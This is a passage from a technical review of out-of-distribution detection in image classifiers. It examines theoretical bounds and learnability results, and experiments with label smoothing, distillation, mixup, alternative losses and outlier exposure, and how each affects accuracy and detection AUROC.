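Their example is a network that recognises dogs by the head and ignores the body. It would confidently label an unfamiliar object "dog" if part of it resembled a dog's head, even if the rest looked like a bag. They call the head "strongly label-related" information and the body "weakly label-related" information, which the classifier discards but a detector needs.

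To show that a classifier's features must omit something, Zhao and Cao split the information that an image carries about its label into two parts:

$$I(X;Y) = I(D;Y) + I(X;Y \mid D)$$

The last term is the information about the label that remains in the image once the features are known. It can't be negative, so $I(X;Y) \geq I(D;Y)$, and they conclude that the features are insufficient for the label. But the two sides are equal whenever the features retain everything the image reveals about its label, however much else they discard.

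Zhao and Cao then assume that a second representation $C$ contains the missing label information and shares nothing with $D$, which gives $I(X;Y) = I(D;Y) + I(C;Y)$. This assumption does not fit their own example well. Suppose the familiar data is half cats and half dogs, the head always reveals the species, and the coat does too because it has one of eight equally common patterns, four found only on cats and four only on dogs. The image, the head and the coat then each carry one bit of information about the label, so the equation would require one to equal two. It fails because the head and the coat carry the same information about the label.

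The example also suggests a better version of the argument. Features that record only the head have $I(D;Y)=1$ and $I(X;D)=1$ bit. Features that also record the coat have the same $I(D;Y)$, but their $I(X;D)$ is 3 bits. With $\beta=0.1$, the bottleneck objective is 0.9 for the head alone and 0.7 for both, so the head alone scores higher. Leaving out the coat loses no information about the label, but a dog's head on a handbag then produces the same features as an ordinary dog, and no detector that uses those features can tell them apart.

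Even this version does not imply that accuracy and detection conflict. If the head is hidden in 10% of the pictures, a network that relies on heads has to guess in those cases and is right 95% of the time overall. A network that also uses coats is right every time, and only this network could detect the handbag. Better classification can therefore remove or add useful information, depending on what distinguishes the known classes. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) develops the related idea that a model can detect only the kinds of difference that training has made it sensitive to.

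It is also doubtful that ordinary training follows the bottleneck objective. Cross-entropy has no term that rewards compression, so any compression must be a side effect. The idea that deep networks compress comes from experiments in which information about the input first rose during training and then fell. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) describes the later evidence from supervised networks as inconsistent. In experiments covered by *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), tanh layers showed compression but ReLU layers did not. Two networks that did not compress generalised very differently, and another network compressed even though it overfitted its data.

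*A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) likewise finds no clear causal link between compression and generalisation. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that accuracy correlated significantly with compression in the final softmax layer but not in the hidden layers. If this holds widely, more accurate networks would lose information mainly in the probabilities that MSP uses, and detectors that use earlier features would be less affected.

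Li and colleagues took a more direct approach and measured what the features of four networks trained on ImageNet contain. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using these features. Unlike a real detector, the oracle had access to the unfamiliar images during training, yet it still could not cleanly separate the hardest ones from familiar images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, though a nonlinear oracle might have reduced it.

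Another part of the detectors' shortfall arose because the features contained a good deal of useful information that the score could not separate from the rest. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that worked best for a particular unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, including the other directions accounted for nearly all of the reducible error. Directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so it is hard to choose them in advance.

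### The sensitive-robust bound

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, argue that detection conflicts with a different kind of accuracy, the classification of altered images. A detector based on MSP works best if the network is unsure about unfamiliar images. If altered images of known classes resemble the unfamiliar ones, the network will become unsure about them too. They call this the "sensitive-robust dilemma" and express it as a lower bound:

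$$L_{\text{cov}} \;\geq\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{sem}}\!\left[\sqrt{L_{\text{det}}(x)-\log K}\,\right] - 2\Delta$$

- $L_{\text{cov}}$ is the average cross-entropy loss on altered images of known classes.
- $L_{\text{det}}(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x)$ measures how far the prediction for an unfamiliar image is from an even split. Its minimum is $\log K$, which it reaches when all $K$ classes are equally probable. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\text{sem}}$ denotes an average over unfamiliar images.
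- $\Delta$ measures how differently networks can behave on the two groups of images. For any pair of networks in the family under study, take how much their predictions disagree on altered images and subtract how much they disagree on unfamiliar ones. $\Delta$ is the largest value this difference can take, and it is at most 1.
- $C$ is a constant that depends on the labels, the two groups of images and the family of networks.

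The proof has three steps. If the detection loss is close to its minimum, predictions for unfamiliar images must be close to an even split across the classes, and a standard inequality bounds the difference. Predictions for altered images must then also be close to an even split, unless $\Delta$ is large. But the correct answer for an altered image is a single class, so a nearly even prediction has a high loss. Lowering the detection loss therefore raises the minimum possible loss on altered images.

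The bound depends heavily on $C$. According to the proof, if every altered image has one unambiguous label, $C$ is at most $1-2/K$, which is 0.8 for ten classes and zero for two. A loss can never be negative, so with two classes the bound rules nothing out. With ten classes, it rules nothing out once $\Delta$ reaches 0.4, or even at $\Delta=0$ if the network gives its top class a probability of 0.47 on every unfamiliar image and divides the rest evenly. In the most favourable case, where the network splits probability exactly evenly across the classes on both groups, the bound guarantees a loss of at least 0.8, while the actual loss is 2.30.

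A network can have a high loss and still be accurate. If it gives the true class of every image a probability of 0.11 and each of the other nine about 0.099, its loss is 2.21, but it classifies every image correctly. The theorem does not cover ID accuracy. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give uncertain predictions on extra images. Its accuracy on familiar images was 96.04%, compared with 96.11% without this training, but its accuracy on noisy versions of those images fell from 87.35% to 72.57%. This result agrees with their explanation, but a bound on the loss does not predict how much accuracy will fall, if at all.

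The argument depends on $\Delta$ being small. One network might answer "cat" for every altered image and another "dog", while both divide their probability evenly on unfamiliar images. They would disagree completely on the altered images and not at all on the unfamiliar ones, so $\Delta$ would be 1 and the bound would be useless. A flexible family of networks contains such a pair whenever the two groups of images can be told apart. Zhang and colleagues reply that unfamiliar images are extremely diverse and that some closely resemble familiar or altered ones. For this overlap to be enough with a fully flexible family and ten classes, though, at least 60% of the unfamiliar images would have to be of a kind that also occurs among the altered ones.

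Their defence is more plausible if it covers only the networks that training tends to produce. A network may be able to treat a noisy image of a dog and an image of an unknown animal differently, but not learn to do so if its training only rewards uncertainty. In that case, the bound describes a tendency of certain training methods rather than a limit on what networks can do.

Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to detectors that use the energy score, whose training loss lowers the logits of unfamiliar images. The loss pushes each logit down in proportion to its softmax probability, so the largest logit falls fastest and the prediction tends to become more uniform. This argument concerns only the direction of training, and they do not prove a separate bound for this case.

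They also say that their analysis does not directly apply to detectors whose output is separate from the class probabilities. This exception suggests that the problem comes from using the same probabilities to express two kinds of uncertainty, as a detector based on MSP must. Li and colleagues distinguish these as uncertainty about which known label is right and uncertainty about whether any label applies. Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, represents the two separately.

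Uncertainty about an altered image is also a drawback only if the network should classify that image. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* argues that a system should discard its predictions for severely corrupted images. If so, part of the loss on the left side of the bound comes from images that the network should refuse to classify.

### Learning detection from familiar examples alone

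A different body of theory asks whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs without having seen one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a longer version of a 2022 conference paper, study classifiers that either name a known class or reject the input. For such a classifier $h$, let $R_I(h)$ be its average loss on familiar inputs, counting both wrong classes and wrongful rejections. Let $R_O(h)$ be its average loss over all unfamiliar inputs, where rejecting an input costs nothing and accepting it counts as an error. If a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs is unfamiliar, the total is

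$$R_\varepsilon(h) = (1-\varepsilon)R_I(h) + \varepsilon R_O(h).$$

Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if some method brings this total ever closer to the lowest achievable value as the number of familiar training examples grows. The guarantee has to hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. For a single such combination with $\varepsilon$ unknown, they prove that detection is learnable exactly when

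$$\min_h R_\varepsilon(h) = (1-\varepsilon)\min_h R_I(h) + \varepsilon \min_h R_O(h)$$

for every $\varepsilon$ from 0 up to but not including 1. (Strictly, the minimum may be a value that classifiers approach without reaching.) The right-hand side lets one classifier handle the familiar inputs and another handle the unfamiliar ones. The left-hand side requires a single classifier for both, so the equation amounts to a formal statement that the two aims do not conflict.

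The equation fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose 20% of familiar inputs look exactly like the unfamiliar ones, and the classifier otherwise makes no mistakes. Accepting the ambiguous inputs gives $R_I=0$ and $R_O=1$, while rejecting them gives $R_I=0.2$ and $R_O=0$. The right-hand side is zero because each loss can separately be zero, but the lowest achievable total is the smaller of $\varepsilon$ and $0.2(1-\varepsilon)$. Accepting the ambiguous inputs is better if 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, but rejecting them is better if half are. Familiar training examples contain no information about this proportion.

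The requirement is stricter when several unfamiliar distributions are possible. One classifier must be nearly optimal on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues call this compatibility and prove that it is necessary and sufficient if there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded.

These theorems concern a different conflict from the one between accuracy and detection that the earlier arguments describe. Fang and colleagues also analyse systems in which a separate detector decides whether to accept an input and an ordinary classifier then names its class. Better detection need not change the classifier's choice among known classes in such a system. Detection instead harms performance on familiar data when the system wrongly rejects familiar inputs. Their AUROC results are even less related to classification,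 because AUROC ignores the classes of the inputs. The corresponding condition for AUROC concerns conflicts between unfamiliar distributions, where the best ranking for one isn't the best for another.

Removing the overlap does not guarantee that detection will succeed. Fang and colleagues show that for suitable neural networks, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Learnability is a guarantee about what happens as the training set grows without limit, so with this many possible inputs it may not help at any realistic training set size.

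Their results are more encouraging for far-OOD detection. The nearest-neighbour detector succeeds in the limit if the inputs are bounded, the known classes are learnable, and a gap of at least some known width separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. They describe near-OOD detection as an open question, since familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap in some near-OOD tasks.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, set class labels aside and ask only whether a method can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. They distinguish uniform learning, in which one training set size is enough for every distribution considered, from non-uniform learning, in which the necessary size can depend on the distribution. Their results for inputs with at least two dimensions are as follows:

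| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | Not always possible | Not always possible |
| A gap of known width separates them | Possible | Possible if familiar inputs lie within a region of known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two distributions has a density that varies smoothly | Possible | Possible under the same size limit |
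| No overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region | Not always possible | Not always possible |
| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Possible | Not always possible, even with a size limit |

The negative result in the first row arises because a finite training set leaves gaps, and unfamiliar inputs could fall in any of them. A method that accepts inputs in the gaps may accept unfamiliar ones, while a method that rejects them also rejects most familiar inputs that are not in the training set. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no method can guarantee an expected error below $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ for every non-overlapping pair. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 9%, barely better than the 10% error from accepting everything. Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a sufficiently simple family of classifiers would make detection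 learnable whenever a perfect classifier exists.

The positive results use strategies similar to those of real detectors. When the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data is known, the method accepts any input within that distance of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. A smooth density has a similar effect without a gap, because the density must fall gradually to zero before it reaches the other group, so few inputs lie near the boundary. This is one possible explanation for why near-OOD detection works at all in practice. The results do not show whether real images satisfy these assumptions, either in pixels or in a network's features.

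A simpler negative result in *GradPCA* (2025) is that, for any detector and any familiar distribution, there is an unfamiliar distribution on which the detector does no better than random guessing. For example, an opponent could choose only unfamiliar images that the detector accepts. Such worst cases need not resemble anything a system will encounter, but they mean that a high AUROC on a few test sets can't establish that a detector works in general.

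### Where a conflict could arise

These arguments suggest that whether detection gets worse as ID accuracy rises depends on how training changes the features and how the detector uses them. A conflict is most likely when a few features are enough to separate the known classes, or when the same probabilities must represent both uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about whether the image is familiar. Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images is more likely to reduce its accuracy on altered images than on familiar ones.

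Richer features or a detector with its own output could avoid these conflicts. Neither can help when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are truly indistinguishable, because the system must then either reject some familiar inputs or accept some unfamiliar ones. The theoretical arguments do not establish how often ordinary training leads to avoidable conflict, or how much it harms performance when it does.

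## Experiments that change the training objective

Controlled experiments can test whether the conflicts that theory allows also arise in practice. The simplest keep the network and images fixed and change only the loss or the training targets. This control matters because popular training recipes change several things at once. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, note that ImageNet recipes often combine label smoothing with mixup. The 56 networks of Krumpl and colleagues include several trained with modern recipes of this kind.

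### Label smoothing

An ordinary training target gives the true class $y$ a probability of 1 and every other class a probability of 0. Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of that probability and divides it equally among all $K$ classes, so the target for class $k$ becomes

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The loss is lowest when the network's output matches these numbers, which happens when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by $\log 91$, or about 4.5. Any greater confidence raises the loss. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such stopping point. Smoothing is popular because it is simple, reduces overfitting and often raises accuracy.

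Smoothing therefore caps confidence at about 0.91 on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar image with a probability of 0.95 ranks below most familiar images if their scores are close to 1, but above nearly all of them if their scores are close to 0.91.

The cap can leave detection unchanged. If smoothing turned every top probability $p$ into $0.9p+0.01$, for both familiar and unfamiliar images, the images would keep the same ranking and AUROC would stay the same. Detection gets worse only if smoothing lowers the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones.

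Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, found that label smoothing can improve accuracy and calibration while making detection worse. They trained a WideResNet, a wider version of ResNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using several smoothing strengths. Smoothing lowered detection AUROC at every strength, and stronger smoothing lowered it more. At the strength that gave the best calibration, accuracy rose on all three datasets, although it fell on CIFAR-10 at two other strengths.

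They explain the result by comparing smoothing with outlier exposure, a method that trains a network to be unsure about extra images from outside the known classes. The smoothed loss for an image $x$ can be rewritten as

$$-(1-\alpha)\log p_y(x) \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x).$$

The second term rewards an even split of probability across classes, and outlier exposure applies the same term to unfamiliar images. Lee and Cheon therefore interpret smoothing as outlier exposure on familiar images, which makes them harder to distinguish from unfamiliar ones. The algebra is right but does not fully explain the result. The first term still acts on the same image and keeps the probability of the true class well above the others. The comparison also does not explain why smoothing would not lower confidence equally on unfamiliar images.

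Smoothing can have the opposite effect on detectors that measure distances between features. In *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) scored each image by its distance to the nearest training image, averaged over several layers. They found that smoothing shrinks these distances for all images, but more for familiar ones. For example, if smoothing shrinks a familiar image's distance from 1 to 0.2 and an unfamiliar image's from 2 to 1, the unfamiliar image goes from twice as far away to five times as far. Their proof that this ratio grows assumes that familiar inputs contract faster and does not derive this from the loss.

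In their tests, smoothing with $\alpha=0.1$ raised AUROC for 17 of 21 pairs of known and unfamiliar datasets, excluding tests on flipped copies of the known images. For a network trained on house numbers, AUROC against CIFAR-10 rose from 72.2% to 85.5%. The gains were small for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where AUROC against CIFAR-100 rose from 57.3% to 59.8%, still below the 63.3% of MSP. All the networks were small, and those for colour images were trained for only ten epochs, so these figures are weak evidence of how much smoothing would help a modern classifier.

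### Detecting mistakes

Researchers have studied the side effects of smoothing most closely in selective classification, where a system rejects images it is likely to misclassify. All the images belong to known classes. Coverage is the share of images the system accepts, and risk is its error rate on those accepted images.

Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label the pixels of street scenes. They varied only the strength of label smoothing and used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to decide which predictions to reject. Smoothing slightly reduced errors when the networks accepted nearly every prediction, but increased them when the networks accepted only their most confident ones. To keep the error rate among accepted ImageNet images within 1%, the smoothed networks had to reject almost every image.

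To explain this, they compared how the two losses change each logit during training. Let $q_k$ be the true probability that an image belongs to class $k$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k-q_k$ for ordinary cross-entropy and $p_k-(1-\alpha)q_k-\alpha/K$ with smoothing. The difference is

$$\alpha\left(q_k-\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a positive difference between the gradients with and without smoothing pushes the logit further down. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the difference for the predicted class is 0.09 if the prediction is certainly right and −0.01 if it is certainly wrong. Smoothing therefore holds down the largest logit mainly on images that the network classifies correctly. If the network fitted all its data perfectly, smoothing would preserve the ranking of correct and incorrect predictions. But real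 networks fit some images better than others, and smoothing pushes the largest logit down much less on confident mistakes.

Measurements on held-out images were consistent with this account. In the smoothed networks, but not the ordinary ones, wrong predictions had larger top logits than right predictions with the same MSP.

Confident mistakes were especially common on altered images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions. For the ordinary ResNet-50, these included 1,148 sketches, of which 74 were misclassified. For the network trained with label smoothing at $\alpha=0.3$, they included 2,362 sketches, of which 647 were misclassified. Smoothing lowered the error rate over the whole mixture but made high confidence less trustworthy.

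A change of score can undo most of this damage without retraining. Logit normalisation, which Xia and colleagues took from earlier work, subtracts the mean from the logits and then divides the largest by the size of the whole set:

$$S_{\text{norm}}(x)=\frac{\max_k z_k}{\left(\sum_k |z_k|^r\right)^{1/r}}$$

They chose the power $r$ on separate validation images. Suppose that the two largest of 100 logits are 10 and 8 for one image and 15 and 13 for another, and that the rest are close to zero. MSP is about 0.88 for both images, but with $r=5$ the normalised score is 0.94 for the first and 0.92 for the second. The normalised score therefore penalises the larger logits that accompany mistakes in smoothed networks. Normalisation made little difference to networks trained without smoothing, because their top logits carried no such extra information.

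Detecting a model's own errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs are different tasks. A photograph that shows two known objects may be hard to label, yet it is familiar. Li and colleagues found that logit-based detectors separated such photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Xia and colleagues found that the energy score, designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, was much worse than MSP at finding mistakes. They left the effect of smoothing on out-of-distribution detection to future work. Their gradient analysis doesn't settle that question, because unfamiliar images have no true class and contribute nothing to the training loss.

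### Distillation

Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same target probability. Knowledge distillation instead trains a network, the student, to match the probabilities of an already trained network, the teacher. The target for a picture of a cat might then give "dog" more probability than "airplane". Many versions first divide the logits by a temperature $T$ to make the probabilities more even. At $T=4$, the logits 5, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20, while at $T=1$ the top probability is 0.94.

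Lee and Cheon found that students had about the same AUROC as their teachers, even when they used outlier exposure to improve the teacher's detection and then trained the student only on familiar images. Outlier exposure lowered the teacher's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.63% to 75.58%, but the student reached 76.80%. In another comparison, the teacher had an AUROC of 94.19% against house numbers, and a student with the same design had 94.50%.

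A network can therefore detect unfamiliar data better without losing accuracy, and suitable targets for familiar images are enough to train it to do both. But these targets came from a teacher whose training included unfamiliar data. Lee and Cheon leave open how to construct such targets from familiar images alone.

Softer targets in general may also explain why a student resembles its teacher. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, separated the two explanations by training one small student network with different teachers and with no teacher. The data were records of encrypted internet traffic from 102 known web services, with traffic from other services as the unfamiliar inputs. The table gives results in per cent. Macro-F1 measures classification quality, counting every class equally, and the last column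 shows the change in AUROC, in points, relative to ordinary training.

| Training | Macro-F1 | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | Change in AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 0 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha=0.05$ | 79.7 | 83.6 | 81.4 | +8.7 |
| Distillation, $T=1$ | 80.6 | 84.3 | 83.4 | −0.3 |
| Distillation, $T=4$ | 79.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 | +7.6 |

Distillation at $T=1$ made almost no difference, because a 96%-accurate teacher gives targets close to the ordinary labels. Distillation at $T=4$ and label smoothing both made detection worse with logit-based scores but much better with the Mahalanobis score, which uses features. Label smoothing gave the larger gain, so the improvement did not require a teacher.

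At $T=4$, the student's pattern of scores moved slightly towards that of its own teacher and away from that of an equally accurate one, so it did learn something specific to its teacher. This did not help it detect unknown services in a familiar category, where the energy score's AUROC fell from 84.6% to 78.8%. The teacher ensemble itself reached only 80.5% on these services.

These results may explain why Lee and Cheon's conclusion about smoothing was the opposite of the one Bahri and colleagues reached. Smoothing can distort the logits while leaving the features easier to use for detection. The evidence is limited because Abbasi added the feature-based scores only after seeing the results of the planned tests, and internet traffic may behave differently from images. Abbasi also cites several image studies in which smoothing harmed detection by collapsing the geometry of the features.

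### Mixup

Mixup changes the images as well as the targets. It blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

With $\lambda=0.7$, a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta distribution with parameter $a$. Small values of $a$ put $\lambda$ near 0 or 1, so one image dominates, and large values put it near one half.

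*On Mixup Training* (2019) found that mixup reduced overconfidence on images from unseen classes and on random noise, but *RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that mixup makes such images harder to detect. The findings are compatible because lower confidence on unfamiliar images improves detection only if confidence on familiar ones falls less.

Pinto and colleagues trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested each on three unfamiliar datasets. Mixup raised ID accuracy in all four cases but lowered AUROC in 11 of the 12 tests. The table shows their results, in per cent, for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. RegMixup is their proposed modification of Mixup.

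| Measure | Ordinary training | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 96.14 | 97.01 | 97.46 |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 76.60 | 81.68 | 83.13 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 88.61 | 83.17 | 89.63 |
| AUROC, house numbers | 96.00 | 87.53 | 96.72 |
| AUROC, TinyImageNet | 86.44 | 84.02 | 90.19 |

Mixup improved accuracy on both in-distribution and shifted data but made unfamiliar data harder to detect. Pinto and colleagues attribute the worse detection to the network almost never training on an unmixed image with its plain label. It learns to spread its probability across classes for every input, so the entropies of its predictions on familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

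RegMixup adds back the ordinary loss on one of the unmixed images:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(x_i,y_i)+L_{\text{CE}}(\tilde x,\tilde y)$$

RegMixup trains the network to be confident about clean images and unsure about mixed ones. Plain mixup worked best with $a$ at about 0.2, which barely alters most images, but RegMixup worked best with $a$ at 10 or 20, which blends images roughly half and half. These blends fit no single class, so they serve as artificial examples of unfamiliar data.

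RegMixup gave higher ID accuracy than ordinary training in all four cases and higher AUROC in all 12 tests, with AUROC gains of 0.1 to 9.6 points. The effects on ImageNet were smaller. Accuracy rose from 76.60% with ordinary training to 77.15% with mixup and 77.68% with RegMixup. On a deliberately difficult set of unfamiliar images, AUROC was 55.97% with ordinary training, 55.54% with mixup and 57.05% with RegMixup, so all three detectors were only slightly better than guessing.

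Other versions of mixup instead improve detection but lower accuracy. *Towards Reliable AI Model Deployments* (2023) describes a method that blends several images at once and needs only one extra epoch of training on familiar data. On CIFAR-100, average AUROC rose from 77.2% to 88%, but accuracy fell from 75.95% to 74.41%. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 91.2% to 96.6% and accuracy fell by 0.37 points. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021), mixing only familiar images somewhat improved detection of unfamiliar classes that closely resembled the known ones, but rarely improved detection of more distant classes. Mixup's effect on detection therefore depends on the details of the mixing and of the loss.

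Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, combined mixup with distillation by using an ordinary teacher's predictions on mixed images. The teacher had never trained on such images, and its predictions mostly reflected confusion. The students still became more accurate, and their overconfidence fell to about a tenth of the baseline level. But better calibration is weak evidence of better detection. In one of Abbasi's experiments, changing the teacher raised the student's calibration error by 0.86 points but also raised its AUROC with the energy score by 2 points.

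### Four losses compared

Smoothing, distillation and mixup all keep cross-entropy and change its targets. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, compared cross-entropy with three losses that organise the classes differently:

- Prototype loss learns one central point per class and trains the network to place each image's features near the point for its class. Softmax over the distances gives the class probabilities.
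- Triplet loss takes an image, a second image of the same class and a third of a different class. It penalises the network unless the squared distance from the first image to the third exceeds that to the second by a set margin. A new image takes the class of its nearest training image.
- Average precision loss ranks images separately for each class and penalises the network when images of other classes rank above images of that class.

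They trained a ResNet-18 five times with each loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. They chose training settings by accuracy on familiar validation images. The table gives average results in per cent:

| Familiar data | Loss | ID accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95 | 88.23 | 90.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | 95.06 | 87.87 | 91.28 |
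| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.56 | 88.85 | 92.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average precision | 94.93 | 88.80 | 92.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10 | 80.94 | 80.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.18 | 79.95 | 79.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.00 | 76.95 | 80.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average precision | 77.21 | 79.32 | 77.68 |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.66 | 83.54 | 91.16 |
| ImageNet-200 | Prototype | 86.07 | 80.78 | 89.73 |
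| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.12 | 74.44 | 84.70 |
| ImageNet-200 | Average precision | 86.71 | 82.47 | 90.54 |

Accuracy and detection appear to trade off in only a few of these comparisons. On CIFAR-10, triplet loss had the lowest accuracy but beat cross-entropy at detection. On CIFAR-100, prototype loss had the highest accuracy but was about a point worse than cross-entropy at near-OOD detection. However, average precision loss matched cross-entropy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and was better at detection, and triplet loss was far worse on all three measures on ImageNet-200. Genç and colleagues suggest that informative triplets are harder to form when there are many classes.

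Losses that gave similar accuracy could also differ in detection. On ImageNet-200, cross-entropy and average precision loss differed by 0.05 points in accuracy but by about a point in near-OOD AUROC. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, particularly in far-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, where the standard deviation across the five runs was as high as 1.42 points.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the familiarity score also varied with the loss. Networks trained with triplet loss used the distance to the nearest training image, those trained with cross-entropy or average precision loss used entropy, and prototype networks used entropy on CIFAR-10 and MSP on the other two datasets. Genç and colleagues say that their results describe these pairings, not the losses alone. The 1.3-point advantage of triplet loss over cross-entropy in far-OOD detection on CIFAR-10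 could easily come from the score, since Sun and colleagues roughly halved the FPR95 of a single CIFAR-10 network by replacing MSP with a nearest-neighbour distance.

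## Training with examples of unfamiliar data

The losses in the previous section need only familiar images. A more direct way to make a network unsure about unfamiliar images is to include some of them in its training. This is outlier exposure, and the extra images are known as outliers. For a classifier, the general objective in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* amounts to minimising

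$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\bigl[L_{\text{out}}(x')\bigr].$$

The first term is cross-entropy on familiar images, the second is a loss on outliers $x'$, and $\lambda$ weights the second term. No collection of outliers can cover everything a system will encounter, so the method works only if what the network learns from them generalises to other unfamiliar images.

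The outliers need screening, because training on one that shows a known class makes the network less confident in that class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) provide a screened set of 300,000 small images on their method's code page, *outlier exposure*. They removed images belonging to the classes of CIFAR and of Places and LSUN, two scene datasets often used for testing.

### Labels for images without a class

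Outliers have no correct label among the known classes, so the experimenter has to choose what the network should output for them.

One option is to give the unfamiliar examples their own class. A network for cats, dogs and airplanes gets a fourth output, "other", whose probability becomes the detection score. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on plant diseases, describes this as a sort of upper bound on achievable performance when the unfamiliar distribution is known and labelled in advance, and notes that this assumption is demanding. Zhao, Cao and Lin (2022), in *Supervision Adaptation Balances In-Distribution Generalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, an early version of a paper treated in detail below, object that outliers from very different sources have to share one class. With a linear last layer, the region of feature space assigned to any class is convex.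 If the network assigns two outliers on opposite sides of a group of cats to "other", it must also assign any cats on the line between them to "other". The network can avoid this by rearranging its features, but then part of its training goes towards something other than telling cats from dogs.

The standard choice for classifiers is a uniform target, which keeps the $K$ known classes and trains the network to divide its probability evenly among them:

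$$L_{\text{out}}(x') = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')$$

A variant called the prior network uses a flat distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities as its target. Another variant pairs each outlier with a random familiar image and penalises the network unless the familiar image has a sufficiently higher log probability. Zhao and colleagues call this ranking loss "outlier exposure", but most other researchers use the name for the uniform target.

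The energy margin works on the energy score instead of the probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues, who proposed that score, also proposed training with it:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[\max(0,\,m_{\text{in}}-S_{\text{energy}}(x))^2\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\bigl[\max(0,\,S_{\text{energy}}(x')-m_{\text{out}})^2\bigr]$$

The loss penalises familiar images that score below $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers that score above $m_{\text{out}}$. It pushes the logits on outliers to be low overall, but doesn't constrain how the network divides its probability among the classes.

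Zhao and colleagues compared four of these labels under the same conditions. They trained four network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with outliers from TinyImageNet (small photographs of 200 kinds of object), LSUN (scenes) or CelebA (faces), and scored images by MSP. The table averages their results over the twelve combinations of network and outlier source, and shows accuracy as the change from ordinary training, in percentage points.

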